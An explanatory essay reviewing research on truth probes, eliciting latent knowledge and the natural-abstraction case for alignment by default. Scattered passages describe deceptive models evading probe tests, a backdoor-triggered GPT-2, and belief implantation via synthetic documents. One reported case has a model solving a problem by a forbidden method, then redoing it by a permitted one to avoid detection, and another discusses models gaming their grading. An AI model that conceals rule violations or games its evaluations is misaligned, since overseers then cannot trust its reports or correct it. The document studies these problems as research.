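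Burns expected stronger models to be different. He imagined training a model to predict news articles from their dates of publication. To predict future articles very well, the model would need information about how events unfold that no human has, and human raters could not check its claims.

Burns argued that such a model would represent whether a statement is true even when no human knows the answer. Suppose a prompt contains questions that the model can answer and people cannot, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue with correct answers to further questions. To do that, it has to infer that the earlier answers were correct, so it needs to represent their truth. Burns allowed that this might require a suitable prompt or a change in training.

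One of his worries was that a model's best information might have no connection to language. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, evaluates board positions far better than people do, but it cannot put its evaluations into words. A language model could similarly use information for prediction without ever computing whether an English sentence about it is true.

Some readers more sceptical than Burns argue that a base model has no view of its own to find, because its training only teaches it to imitate the people who wrote the text. On this view, the nearest thing to its own knowledge would be some average of human opinions. But much of the text a model has to predict does not depend on anyone's opinion. Match results, instrument readings and the output of computer programs all appear in training text, and a model predicts them better if it has learned about their causes. The same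 applies to the articles in Burns's example, because their content depends on the events they report.

### Finding the model's own view

If a strong model had features both for human opinion and for its own view, CCS might find either. Burns hoped to separate them without labels, and his plan rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them, for example by searching repeatedly for a consistent feature that is uncorrelated with those already found.
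3. One of them is the model's own view of whether the statement is true.
4. Some further property, which researchers can check without labels, picks out that one.

Burns expected 1 to 3 bits of information to be enough for the last step, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. He thought even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

Burns describes a test for the simplest case, with just two candidates, and credits it to the researcher Beth Barnes. The test uses questions that the model can answer and people cannot. A feature for human opinion should score near 0.5, meaning "I don't know", while a feature for the model's own view should score close to 0 or 1. Researchers don't need to know the answers, only that people have no opinion on the questions.

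One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant evidence. A feature for human opinion would then give answers just as confident as those from a feature for the model's view. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The reader accepted this but suggested that a deceptive model might recognise the test and produce only activations that match human beliefs.

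The test also fails on questions that neither people nor the model can answer, because both features would then score about 0.5. The method used to find the candidate features could also distort the result. CCS rewards scores near 0 and 1 on every question, so if its training data included questions that people cannot answer, the loss would penalise a feature that accurately represents human opinion. Confidence also doesn't identify whose view a feature represents, since a model could represent the views of someone who is overconfident and wrong.

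Burns considers a harder case, in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI would know as much as the model, so it would be confident about the same questions. If researchers had both sets of answers without knowing which was honest, they could try to predict where the two would disagree from the activations behind each set. Burns suggests that this should be easier with the activations behind the dishonest answers, because an AI has to keep track of its lies to tell them. This is only a sketch, and it depends on the simulated AI lying deliberately.

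### How many believers can a model represent?

The plan depends heavily on there being few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues reject this assumption. Language models can represent a very large number of features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own. Adding consistency requirements for "and", "or" and probability would not rule these sets out, because a believer's opinions can meet those requirements too.

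Burns had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a model has little reason to compute whether Bill Gates would accept a statement unless the prompt mentions him. So the disagreement is partly about whose views a model computes when it processes a statement with no speaker.

The experiments described so far give some support to each side. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods sorted politicians' factual claims by political leaning, so at least one feature other than truth can be prominent without any prompting. But Farquhar and colleagues' best-known example, Alice's opinion of a film review, may involve only matching words. They also built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that followed those beliefs. They found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy, so the experiment did not demonstrate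 that models represent other believers in this way, though they still thought it very likely.

A comment on Burns's essay shows how the number of candidates could be enormous even if a model represents no believers. Suppose a model stores three unrelated facts along separate axes, with activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the negation of each fact has the opposite sign. The direction (1, 1, 1) then gives every fact a score of 1 and every negation a score of −1, so it marks truth. But the direction (1, 1, −1) is just as consistent, and it matches the opinions of someone who is wrong about only the third fact.

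With three facts there are 2³ = 8 such directions, and with d facts there are 2^d. If a model stored all 1,000 facts from the earlier example this way, human labels for the 970 undisputed facts would still leave 2³⁰ directions, more than a billion, that fit every label. One of these matches the truth on the 30 disputed facts, and another matches human opinion on them.

The commenter thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but suggested that a model might store facts in groups, such as those one political party accepts and the other denies. Truth would then be one combination of groups among many. Another commenter replied that the number of features in a model cannot grow exponentially, because the model has a limited number of parameters. Both points can be right, because even if a model computes only a limited number of features, a probe can combine them in far more ways.

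The transfer experiments are evidence against the extreme version, in which every fact has its own axis. Poulis and colleagues' probes for one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. If every fact had its own axis, a direction learned from sums would have given all the city statements a score of zero. Models must therefore encode something that true statements on different subjects share, which greatly reduces the number of plausible directions. But people don't dispute which of these statements about cities and sums are true, so the shared property could still be that people accept them.

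### Is honesty simpler than imitation?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed with much of Burns's essay but thought the contrast between methods with and without labels mattered less than Burns suggested. He argued in a comment that both kinds of method work if the model encodes truth simply enough. If truth lies along one direction, a probe can compute it with just a weighted sum. Working out an answer that would look true to a human takes much more computation, so a method restricted to simple probes should find truth instead.

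This helps with the 30 human errors in the example. If the model encodes its own view along one direction and has no simple feature for human opinion, a linear probe cannot reproduce the pattern of human mistakes. It would follow the model's view instead and appear to get some labels wrong. Researchers could use those apparent errors to decide which of their own beliefs to check.

A language model may already compute what people would say, since that is much of what its training rewards. If it encodes the result along a separate direction, a probe for human opinion is just as simple as a probe for the model's own view, so simplicity alone can't distinguish them. Christiano did not see other truth-like features as a big problem, provided that the model encodes truth very simply. He was more worried about models that understand things people don't, because he saw less reason for them to encode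 natural-language claims about those things simply.

Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would remain simpler than producing whatever answer training rewards most, at least for some time past human level. Burns put about 75% to 80% on his hypothesis that strong models will represent the truth of statements beyond human knowledge, or that researchers could easily get them to. Most of that probability came from the second possibility, so he must have put less than 40% on models doing this with no change to the prompt or the training. The two claims differ slightly, and the men seem to have disagreed more about how much the CCS results had shown than about the chances.

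### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had studied a more general form of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, which people use to search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the picture looks fine while something terrible happens. The model may have the information that this will happen, and the problem is how to get it out.

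In the standard example, a diamond sits on a pedestal in a guarded room. One network, the predictor, predicts the video from the room's camera. A second network, the reporter, uses the predictor's activations to answer questions. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answers. The training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words.
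- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows where the two come apart. The question is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is. | diamond in place | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera. | diamond in place | yes | no |

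If people can label only cases where the camera is reliable, both reporters get every training question right. If people also unknowingly label some cases where the camera has been hacked, their labels favour the human simulator. A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and a probe that reads a feature for human opinion is a human simulator. The two situations match the example with 1,000 statements, first without the 30 human errors and then with them.

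In early 2022 the center offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but none solved the problem. The center judged proposals by the worst case, so one plausible way for a method to fail was enough to count against it.

Some proposals would reward the reporter for giving different answers when the predictor's activations differ. This should favour the translator over a human simulator, which gives the same answer whether or not a thief has hacked the camera, because the video is the same. But the reporter could vary its answers without making them informative, by using the activations to choose at random among the situations that a viewer would consider possible.

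Another proposal was to reject any reporter that helps a second AI predict human behaviour, since a human simulator must contain a description of how people think. The center's counterexample is a simulator scrambled so that no other system can use that description. A third group of proposals would penalise reporters that use many of the predictor's activations. This fails whenever determining what a person would believe takes fewer activations than determining what happened.

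Linear probes avoid some of these problems because a weighted sum is too simple to simulate human reasoning. A linear probe can output what a person would think only if the predictor already computes it. A predictor trained on video might not need to, which would make a linear probe fairly safe. But a language model is trained on human writing, and computing what people would think helps it predict that writing.

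### What training by feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematical form. They separate the true causal structure of the world from the agent's own model of it, which we can call A. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, meaning that the answer y to a question about Y satisfies

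Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations)

for every other possible answer y′. An agent that has only weak evidence can therefore be honest and wrong.

Their first theorem is that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough agent with the information to work out Y will always guess it correctly, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. This suggests that people could teach honesty by rewarding true answers.

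A model rewarded by a human evaluator may learn to track the evaluator's opinion instead of the truth. Friedl and colleagues use the example of an agent that judges whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer checking its answers. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would conclude. They call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. The two kinds of agent behave differently only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

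Two more theorems cover the two cases from the earlier example. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. With 1,000 statements and 30 learnable errors, the simulator would collect 1,000 rewards and a truthful agent only 970. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the simulator and the truthful agent both collect every reward. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may then produce either.

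The theorem shows that rewards alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods often favour the simpler of two solutions that earn the same reward, so the result leaves open Christiano's question of whether honesty is simpler than imitation. The theorem also covers only training that depends on an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use activations. Probe results are similarly ambiguous, but for a different reason: researchers train and test probes with labels that people supply.

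Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if a question does not correspond to anything in the agent's model. For example, someone who has never heard of relativity might ask whether two distant events happened at the same time. A physicist can explain why there is no single answer, but a probe with two possible outputs must output one. Some of our questions might likewise have no single answer in a stronger model's terms, and its truth feature could then disagree with human opinion even though neither the model nor the people had made a simple mistake.

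### Models trained to make errors

Experiments can create a disagreement on purpose. Friedl and colleagues cite a study in which Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to judge statements correctly when the prompt included a character named Alice and to make systematic errors when the character was named Bob. Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts.

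Probes in the middle layers usually indicated the correct verdict even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any in the probe's training set. For example, if the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.15 with Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would give a probe an AUROC of 0.15 + 0.89 × 0.80 = 0.86 with Bob.

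The result for harder questions matters most here, because people who oversee a strong model will be able to label easy questions but will need answers to hard ones. It also shows that a probe need not follow what the current speaker would say. But Bob is a poor stand-in for human opinion. The model learned his unusual, systematic error late in training, through fine-tuning, whereas human opinion shapes almost all the text that a model learns from. People would also have given the correct answers, so a feature for human opinion could have produced the same result.

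### Facts that nobody believed

Fine-tuning can also give a model false information that no real person accepts. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues had a language model write many documents that treat a false claim as true, then fine-tuned other models on them. To measure how deeply the models had absorbed the claim, they tested whether it affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether the models still affirmed it when challenged directly, and whether linear probes could tell it from genuine knowledge.

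The method often met all three standards, and it implanted claims more deeply than prompting a model with them or editing a few of its weights. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These were easier to dislodge, and the models represented them differently from things they had learned in the ordinary way.

If a truth probe followed actual human opinion, it should have kept marking the implanted claims as false, since people's opinions had not changed. So these results support the idea that the feature follows the information in the model. The exception is also consistent with this idea, because a claim that conflicts with much of what the model has learned is hard to fit into its world model, however many documents state it.

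Before fine-tuning, a Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly likely to be synthetic, often nearly as likely as documents that carried an explicit warning that they were synthetic. Training on them still changed what it treated as true. After fine-tuning, models rated the documents on the topic they were trained on as more realistic than before. For the more plausible claims, including ones about abortion in Kansas and a decision by the FDA, the US drug regulator, they rated the documents as more realistic than a sample of ordinary web pages. A careful person would not treat a source they believed to be fake this way, though people sometimes remember a claim and forget where it came from.

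But a model can only estimate human opinion from text, and the implanted documents change that estimate too. If hundreds of articles treat a drug approval as an accepted fact, the model learns both that the approval happened and that people believe it did. A feature that tracks what people would say would then change together with one that tracks what is true.

Researchers could settle this with documents in which popular opinion contradicts the evidence. The documents might describe an invented lake that is 40 metres deep according to every instrument reading, boat accident and engineering plan, although everyone who lives nearby insists that it is 20 metres deep. The model would first have to show that it had learned both the depth and the local belief, by predicting that a 30-metre anchor line will not reach the bottom and that residents will say it will. Researchers could then apply an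 existing truth probe to the sentence "The lake is 40 metres deep." A high score would mean that the feature follows the model's world model, and a low score would suggest that it follows opinion. They would need many cases, including some where most people are right, so that the probe could not succeed by favouring unpopular claims.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a truth probe usually came to favour a false claim only after training on a coherent world in which the claim was true. This is the closest existing evidence, but people in such a world would presumably believe the claim too.

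### Common misconceptions

Misconceptions are a natural version of the same test, because many people believe them even though they are false. Li and colleagues' best probe did well on TruthfulQA, although the style of the answers may partly explain this.

Label-free methods did worse on TruthfulQA. With a plain prompt, Farquhar and colleagues could not see separate groups of true and false answers when they plotted Chinchilla's activations. The groups became somewhat clearer with prompts that warned against common myths. This may be because the model represents both what people commonly believe and what is correct, and the prompt affects which is more prominent.

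Even a perfect result on misconceptions would rule out only the view that the feature represents what most people believe. The feature could still represent expert opinion, because researchers know that a popular belief is mistaken only because experts have said so, and the experts' corrections are also in the training text. For example, a probe that rejects the claim that we use only 10% of our brains may be tracking neuroscientists' opinion instead of the public's. Tests that use beliefs from past eras have the same limitation, since modern experts have already corrected those beliefs.

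### Questions that AI settles first

To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers need questions that a model can answer and experts cannot. Until recently, hardly any such questions had answers that people could later verify. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. No published experiment seems to have applied a truth probe to this conjecture or to any other question that AI settled before people did.

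Such an experiment would be hard because a probe reads the activations that a model computes as it processes a statement, and no model is likely to find a long proof in that time. If researchers applied the probe to the conjecture alone, it might well follow expert opinion simply because the model had not yet worked out that the conjecture was false. They could instead apply it after the model had reasoned its way to a disproof, but they would then need to check that the probe wasn't just detecting the conclusion stated in the text. Comparing the correct argument with a similar one that contains a subtle error would help. The model's training data would also have to predate the announcement, since later text reports the result and the experts now accept it.

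Forecasting might be an easier place to start, and it is close to Burns's example of predicting the news. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends on a known date and write statements about later events, which nobody could have known to be true or false then but anyone can check now. They could train a probe on undisputed facts, apply it unchanged to these statements, and compare its scores with forecasts that people had published by the same date. If the scores only matched those forecasts, the feature might represent human opinion. If they predicted the outcomes of events on which forecasters had been evenly split, human opinion could not explain the result.

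## If the concept is shared, does that support alignment by default?

If a model's truth feature did everything that the human concept of truth requires, the model would have learned a human concept just by predicting text, and would encode it simply enough for a linear probe to find. Alignment by default is the claim that ordinary training, with no special breakthrough, may produce AI whose aims are acceptable to people. For that to happen, models would have to learn human values in a similar way, and later training would have to turn those values into the models' aims.

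### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth made the case for alignment by default in *Alignment By Default* in 2020, two years before Burns and colleagues introduced CCS. He starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values somewhere, but nothing in it would mark which of its numbers were the values. Wentworth therefore thinks the hard part is pointing to human values inside a model, since any sufficiently good predictor will contain them.

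Wentworth answers that real networks cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Most details of a tree, such as the exact position of each molecule, make no difference to anything far away, because noise hides their effects. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps only the information that does matter far away. Many different learners should arrive at the same summary, because it lets them predict distant things with little computation. Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often represent trees with a single neuron or direction.

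A natural abstraction of many variables X₁, …, Xₙ is a compact summary F(X) that, once known, leaves most of them approximately independent of one another. Suppose 100 thermometers in a room each read T + e, where T is the room's temperature, with a variance of 4, and e is the thermometer's own error, with a variance of 1. Any two readings have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Once T is known, the correlation is zero because only the separate errors remain, so T is the natural abstraction. Two learners that saw different halves of the thermometers would arrive at nearly the same T, because the error in an average of 50 readings has a variance of only 1/50.

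Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that it includes information about people's values, much as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, will have a simple representation of human values.

The next stage is training on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy for their values, because a network that learned to predict people's ratings perfectly would also learn their mistakes. But if the network already represents human values, using them is an easy way to score well. This works only if the data is good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal exactly how people produced the ratings. Wentworth warns that there may be no such data. He puts the chance of success at 10% to 20%, assuming the network does represent values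 simply.

Multiplying the two estimates gives 7% to 14%, and Wentworth's overall estimate is about 10%. He gives perhaps half that for the long term, when aligned systems would have to help align their more powerful successors. He expects deception to be the most likely failure, because people who keep whichever systems seem to behave well may select for the appearance of alignment. But he also thinks success would be unusually valuable, because an AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without passing on an error that grew with each generation.

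### Reading a model's knowledge without asking it

Wentworth's framework also suggests a way to find out, without training a reporter on human answers, what a model predicts will happen. In the example of the diamond and the hacked camera, the variables would be the frames of the predicted video. If the diamond has a tiny scratch, the scratch should appear in every frame that shows that diamond. But if the model predicts that a thief will cover the camera with a screen showing an unscratched copy, a scratch in an early frame would not help predict what the later frames show. The early and late diamonds would then be two separate abstractions in the model's probabilities, and researchers could in principle detect this without anyone judging whether the diamond was still there.

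This is only a sketch. The mathematics yields one summary that mixes the diamond with the wall and the lighting, which researchers would need to separate. A perfect copy of the diamond, including its scratch, would be undetectable. The predictor might also never compute what happens behind the screen, since it only has to predict the picture. Researchers would then have to work that out from what the predictor has learned about how objects move.

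The method is meant to find the things that statements are about, whereas a truth probe is meant to find a property of the statements themselves. A network could represent a diamond without computing whether the sentence "The diamond is in the vault" is true. So truth probes are only indirect evidence for Wentworth's view, and their failure would not refute it.

### Who argues for which step?

The argument from truth probes to optimism about alignment has five steps, and different writers defend different steps. Marks and Tegmark argue that probes separate true statements from false ones and that models therefore have a truth feature. Herrmann and Levinstein explain what a representation must do to count as a belief, but do not conclude that the feature is the human concept of truth. Wentworth and the Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* both argue that models may learn human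 values and that training may lead models to pursue them.

Neither of those essays relies on truth probes. Wentworth's evidence is that networks represent things like trees, and the Cosmos Institute's is that human writing is full of norms. The full chain is therefore a reconstruction that joins arguments made for separate reasons. However, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, mention similar safety arguments, which assume that models growing more alike must be converging on the truth.

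### Do different models arrive at the same feature?

If truth is a natural abstraction, models with different designs and training should learn it independently. Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

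*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Francesco Karim Vicidomini, provides some evidence about truth in particular. Truth directions from two models are not directly comparable, because the 17th activation in one model has nothing to do with the 17th in the other. So Vicidomini compared how each model arranges many narrow truth directions:

1. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as people's mother tongues or citizenship, take 60 pairs of sentences that differ only in one true or false ending.
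2. Find the main direction along which the activations for the two sentences in a pair differ.
3. Compute the cosine between every two of the 33 directions, which gives 528 numbers.
4. Correlate these numbers with the same numbers from another model, leaving out kinds of fact that either model seems not to know.

Measurements vary slightly with the sample of sentences, and this noise lowers the correlation between models. If repeated measurements of one model correlate at r₁ and those of another at r₂, the highest correlation to expect between the two models is √(r₁r₂), so Vicidomini divided the observed correlation by this ceiling. For example, if r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.9, the ceiling is about 0.85, and an observed correlation of 0.68 becomes 0.80.

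The 14 models came from six families and had fewer than 4 billion parameters each. Corrected correlations for the 91 pairs of models ranged from 0.49 to 0.98, with an average of 0.80 overall, 0.86 within families and 0.79 between them. There was almost no agreement near the start of the networks, so the wording of the sentences does not explain the result.

But a correlation ignores anything that raises all the cosines equally, as a general truth direction would if it contributed equally to all 33 kinds of fact. The study therefore shows that the same kinds of truth resemble each other in different models. All the models might place truth about mother tongues close to truth about the languages people speak simply because the subjects are related. Post-training can also disturb the pattern. Gemma-2-2B's average agreement with the other models was 0.78 for the base version but only 0.67 for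 the chat version, although post-training barely changed the pattern in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Probes that move between models

Moving a direction from one model to another is a more direct test, but it requires a translation. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, ran the same texts through two models and looked for the matrix M that minimises

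‖B − AM‖,

where each row of A holds the first model's activations for one text, and the same row of B holds the second model's. A direction v in the first model then becomes vM in the second.

One study translated directions for 11 concepts between the chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Without intervention, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to the test questions. Adding Qwen2's translated direction for harmfulness made 96% of Llama 2's answers harmful, the same percentage as adding Llama 2's own direction. A translation learned from texts about one concept also worked for other concepts.

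Truth was not among the 11 concepts. The closest was hallucination, and the results for it were mixed. Qwen2's direction raised the probability that Llama 2 gave to hallucinated answers from 81% to 90%, the same increase that Llama 2's own direction produced. In Llama 3.1, neither its own direction nor a translated one made a noticeable difference.

Successful translation also doesn't show that a concept is natural. If M translates activations well in general, it will translate any direction, including one that marks prompts ending in "Banana". The experiment is better evidence that models encode the same information about texts than that they divide the world into the same concepts.

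Other transfer experiments have different weaknesses. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a small model to a larger one without retraining. The probes did better than chance on most datasets, but the two models belonged to the same family. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) described each activation by its similarity to others so that different families could be compared. A probe trained to detect lies in one family then worked in two others, with an average AUROC of 0.93. This fell to 0.82 when Nyoma also changed how the prompts elicited lies. Some prompts for lies were role-play instructions, while the honest ones were short questions, so the probe may partly have detected the type of prompt.

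Usama and Chang's probes hardly transferred between models. They trained each probe to predict whether one model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to another model. The probes were 66% accurate on average, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But a probe for success may mainly detect how difficult a problem is, so this result is weak evidence about whether models share a feature for the truth of statements.

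Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scored each attention head by how well a probe on it could tell answers that fit a given text or picture from ones that did not. The scores of Vicuna-7B and two models built from it correlated at 0.51 to 0.64, even when the test data differed. With the unrelated Mistral-7B, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08. This is weak evidence against convergence because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could have equally good heads for the task in different places and still show no correlation.

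### Agreement about the world or about the text?

What makes models alike is also unclear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers disagree about what models are converging to. Usama and Chang found that some of the similarity comes from the models' design. They used a score that is high when two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Networks with random weights averaged 0.86, while trained ones averaged 0.61. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of measure and found that three models with similar designs were closer to one another than to a fourth model with a different design.

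Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.90) than on ones that most got right (0.83). If models converged because they represented the world accurately, we might expect the opposite. Maths problems did fit that expectation, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so the models that succeed have to work alike, but they did not test this explanation.

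*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that the follow-up study *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as representations grow.

Even if every truth feature matched perfectly, there would be a more basic problem, because all these models learned from human text. Vicidomini ruled out a different shared origin. Some of the small models had learned partly by imitating larger ones, which might have passed on the same features. But TinyLlama and OLMo-2, which learned from human text without such a teacher, agreed with the others better than the Llama and Gemma models did.

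Suppose models would have matching truth features 95% of the time if truth were a natural abstraction, and 90% of the time if they only absorbed a pattern in human writing. Someone who began with even odds between these explanations would, after seeing the features match, give the natural abstraction explanation a probability of only about 51%, or 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90).

A better test would train separate models on two bodies of text that describe the same events but were written by people with different mistaken beliefs. It would show whether the models' features converge on what happened or whether each model's features match what its own writers believed. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) used a related method, controlling how much the training data or tasks of two models overlapped. Usama and Chang cite it as showing that both kinds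 of overlap make models more alike.

Comparing probe scores with many people's judgments would test more directly whether a model shares the human concept, especially for borderline claims such as "France is hexagonal". Researchers have mostly compared probes with fixed labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that the scores of probes trained on such labels are not necessarily degrees of belief. A score of 0.6 for the hexagon claim would therefore not necessarily correspond to people's hesitation about it.

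A concept of truth learned from human text may be more likely to resemble the human concept than one learned from physical data alone, which would help alignment. But this shared origin weakens the expectation that stronger systems will keep the concept. A system that learns mainly from experiments or simulated games should still have it if every good predictor needs it, but if models have it only because they imitate people, it may fade as they learn from other sources.

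### From truth to values

Truth is an unusually easy concept to identify, partly because of its logical structure. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" throughout, "A and B" would be labeled true when only one part was, which breaks the rule for "and". Consistency constrains values much less. Someone who prefers peace to a truce and a truce to war must also prefer peace to war to be consistent. But someone with the reverse preferences is just as consistent, so we can't use this rule to distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

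There is also plenty of evidence about what is true. Someone who is wrong about where a bridge is will fail to cross the river, and many independent texts will record its actual location. But no instrument measures whether loyalty matters more than fairness.

This contrast is less of a problem for Wentworth than it first appears, because he needs models to learn what people value, not what is objectively good. What people value is a fact about them, which they reveal whenever they complain, apologise or choose a job. A model that predicts human writing has a vast amount of evidence about it.

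But people may not share a single set of values. Suppose the thermometers were spread over ten rooms with independent temperatures. Even if we knew the average temperature of all ten rooms, two readings from the same room would still have a correlation of about 0.78, so the average would be a poor summary and a good predictor would represent each room separately. If people's values differ as much as those temperatures, the natural abstraction may be a list of what each kind of person wants. In that case, the model would have no single feature for human values, and someone would have to decide how to combine the values of different people.

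Experiments on value-related features have tested easier concepts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the ethical probes transferred well to other kinds of truth, but they were trained on statements about actions that most people would condemn or accept. Huang and colleagues translated a direction for fairness, but measured fairness by how often the model used terms such as "women" and "female". A direction that changes how often a model uses a few words may have little to do with what people mean by fairness.

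The Cosmos Institute argues that learning a language involves learning its norms, because a model cannot predict conversations well without encoding that a promise binds the speaker or that an accusation calls for a reply. It acknowledges that a model that masters such conventions may not learn full standards of what is fair or harmful, but suggests there may be no sharp boundary between the conventions and those standards.

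It also cites a March 2026 study of people playing strategic games. In games with many rounds, where players can reward or punish one another, base models predicted people's choices better than chat models did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. This is good evidence that base models learn how people treat each other, but predicting that a player will retaliate does not require approving of retaliation.

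A feature for values would also have to be more accurate than a feature for truth if an AI used it to choose plans. Suppose it scores 10,000 plans and gets only one badly wrong, a disastrous plan that it ranks first. It would be 99.99% accurate, but an AI that carried out the highest-scoring plan would choose the disaster. Searching for the highest-scoring option tends to find errors that tests on random examples may miss.

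### From concept to motive

Even a perfect representation of human values would not make a model care about them. A con artist needs to know what the victim owns and believes and what would seem trustworthy, and can deceive more effectively with better information about truth and human values.

Nyoma's experiments illustrate this by comparing two ways for a model to give the same wrong answers. One version of GPT-2, an old and small language model, learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the activity in each model lay outside its main patterns, using

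1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

where the σ values are the strengths of the patterns in the activations, from strongest to weakest. The result was 0.165 when the first model gave wrong answers, compared with 0.076 when it answered correctly and 0.077 for the model that had learned only errors.

Nyoma interprets the difference as a conflict between what the first model represents and what it outputs. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, so the word itself may have contributed to the difference. If the interpretation is right, a model that lies can still have a truth feature, and that feature can help researchers detect the lie. The feature would then be useful for monitoring models, whether or not it made them honest.

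Chat models have also concealed what they did even when researchers had not trained them to lie. The Cosmos Institute describes an example from the documentation of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In rare cases, Mythos found an answer by a method it was not allowed to use, then solved the problem again by a permitted method to avoid detection. Its grasp of the rule helped it hide the violation, because it needed information about which method was allowed, which one it had used and what a reviewer would see.

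Paul Christiano's views show that someone can be optimistic about reading a model's knowledge and still be very concerned about its motives. He had thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would remain simpler for a model than giving whatever answer training rewards most. But at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model can learn to do this even if it encodes the truth simply.

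### The case for optimism

A shared concept would still make alignment easier. Teaching a model honesty from scratch might take examples of every kind of dishonesty, but if the model already has a feature that covers them all, training only has to select it. Joshi and colleagues saw something like this when fine-tuning on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths. Similarly, if a model had 1,024 candidate features for what people want, ten yes-or-no examples could pick out the right one, provided each example ruled out half of the remaining candidates.

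However, if training includes only cases that people can check, rewards alone cannot separate "be honest" from "be honest when someone can check", as in the theorems of Friedl and colleagues. This is also why Wentworth's estimate is lower for pursuing values (10% or 20%) than for representing them (70%).

The Cosmos Institute is more optimistic than Wentworth because it thinks a model learns most of its aligned behaviour before anyone rewards it. A language model first learns from an enormous record of people judging, excusing and helping each other, whereas in older arguments about AI risk, the system was often given a goal and optimised it without regard for human norms. Post-training then makes some of the behaviour the model has already learned more likely. The Institute therefore expects models trained on human text to be partly aligned.

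The essay names two observations that would refute the claim that human text contributes to alignment. One is a base model whose tendency to act like a person did not depend on how a prompt was framed. The other is an agent that had never learned from anything people produced but was just as easy to align as a language model. But failing to observe these would not show that the contribution is large enough, which is the more important question for safety.

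The essay also considers the objection that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not necessarily a saint. It replies that a model trained on the whole range of human judgment has learned the norms that make post-training work. This explains how post-training can produce saintly behaviour so easily, but it doesn't show whether the model is still playing a role.

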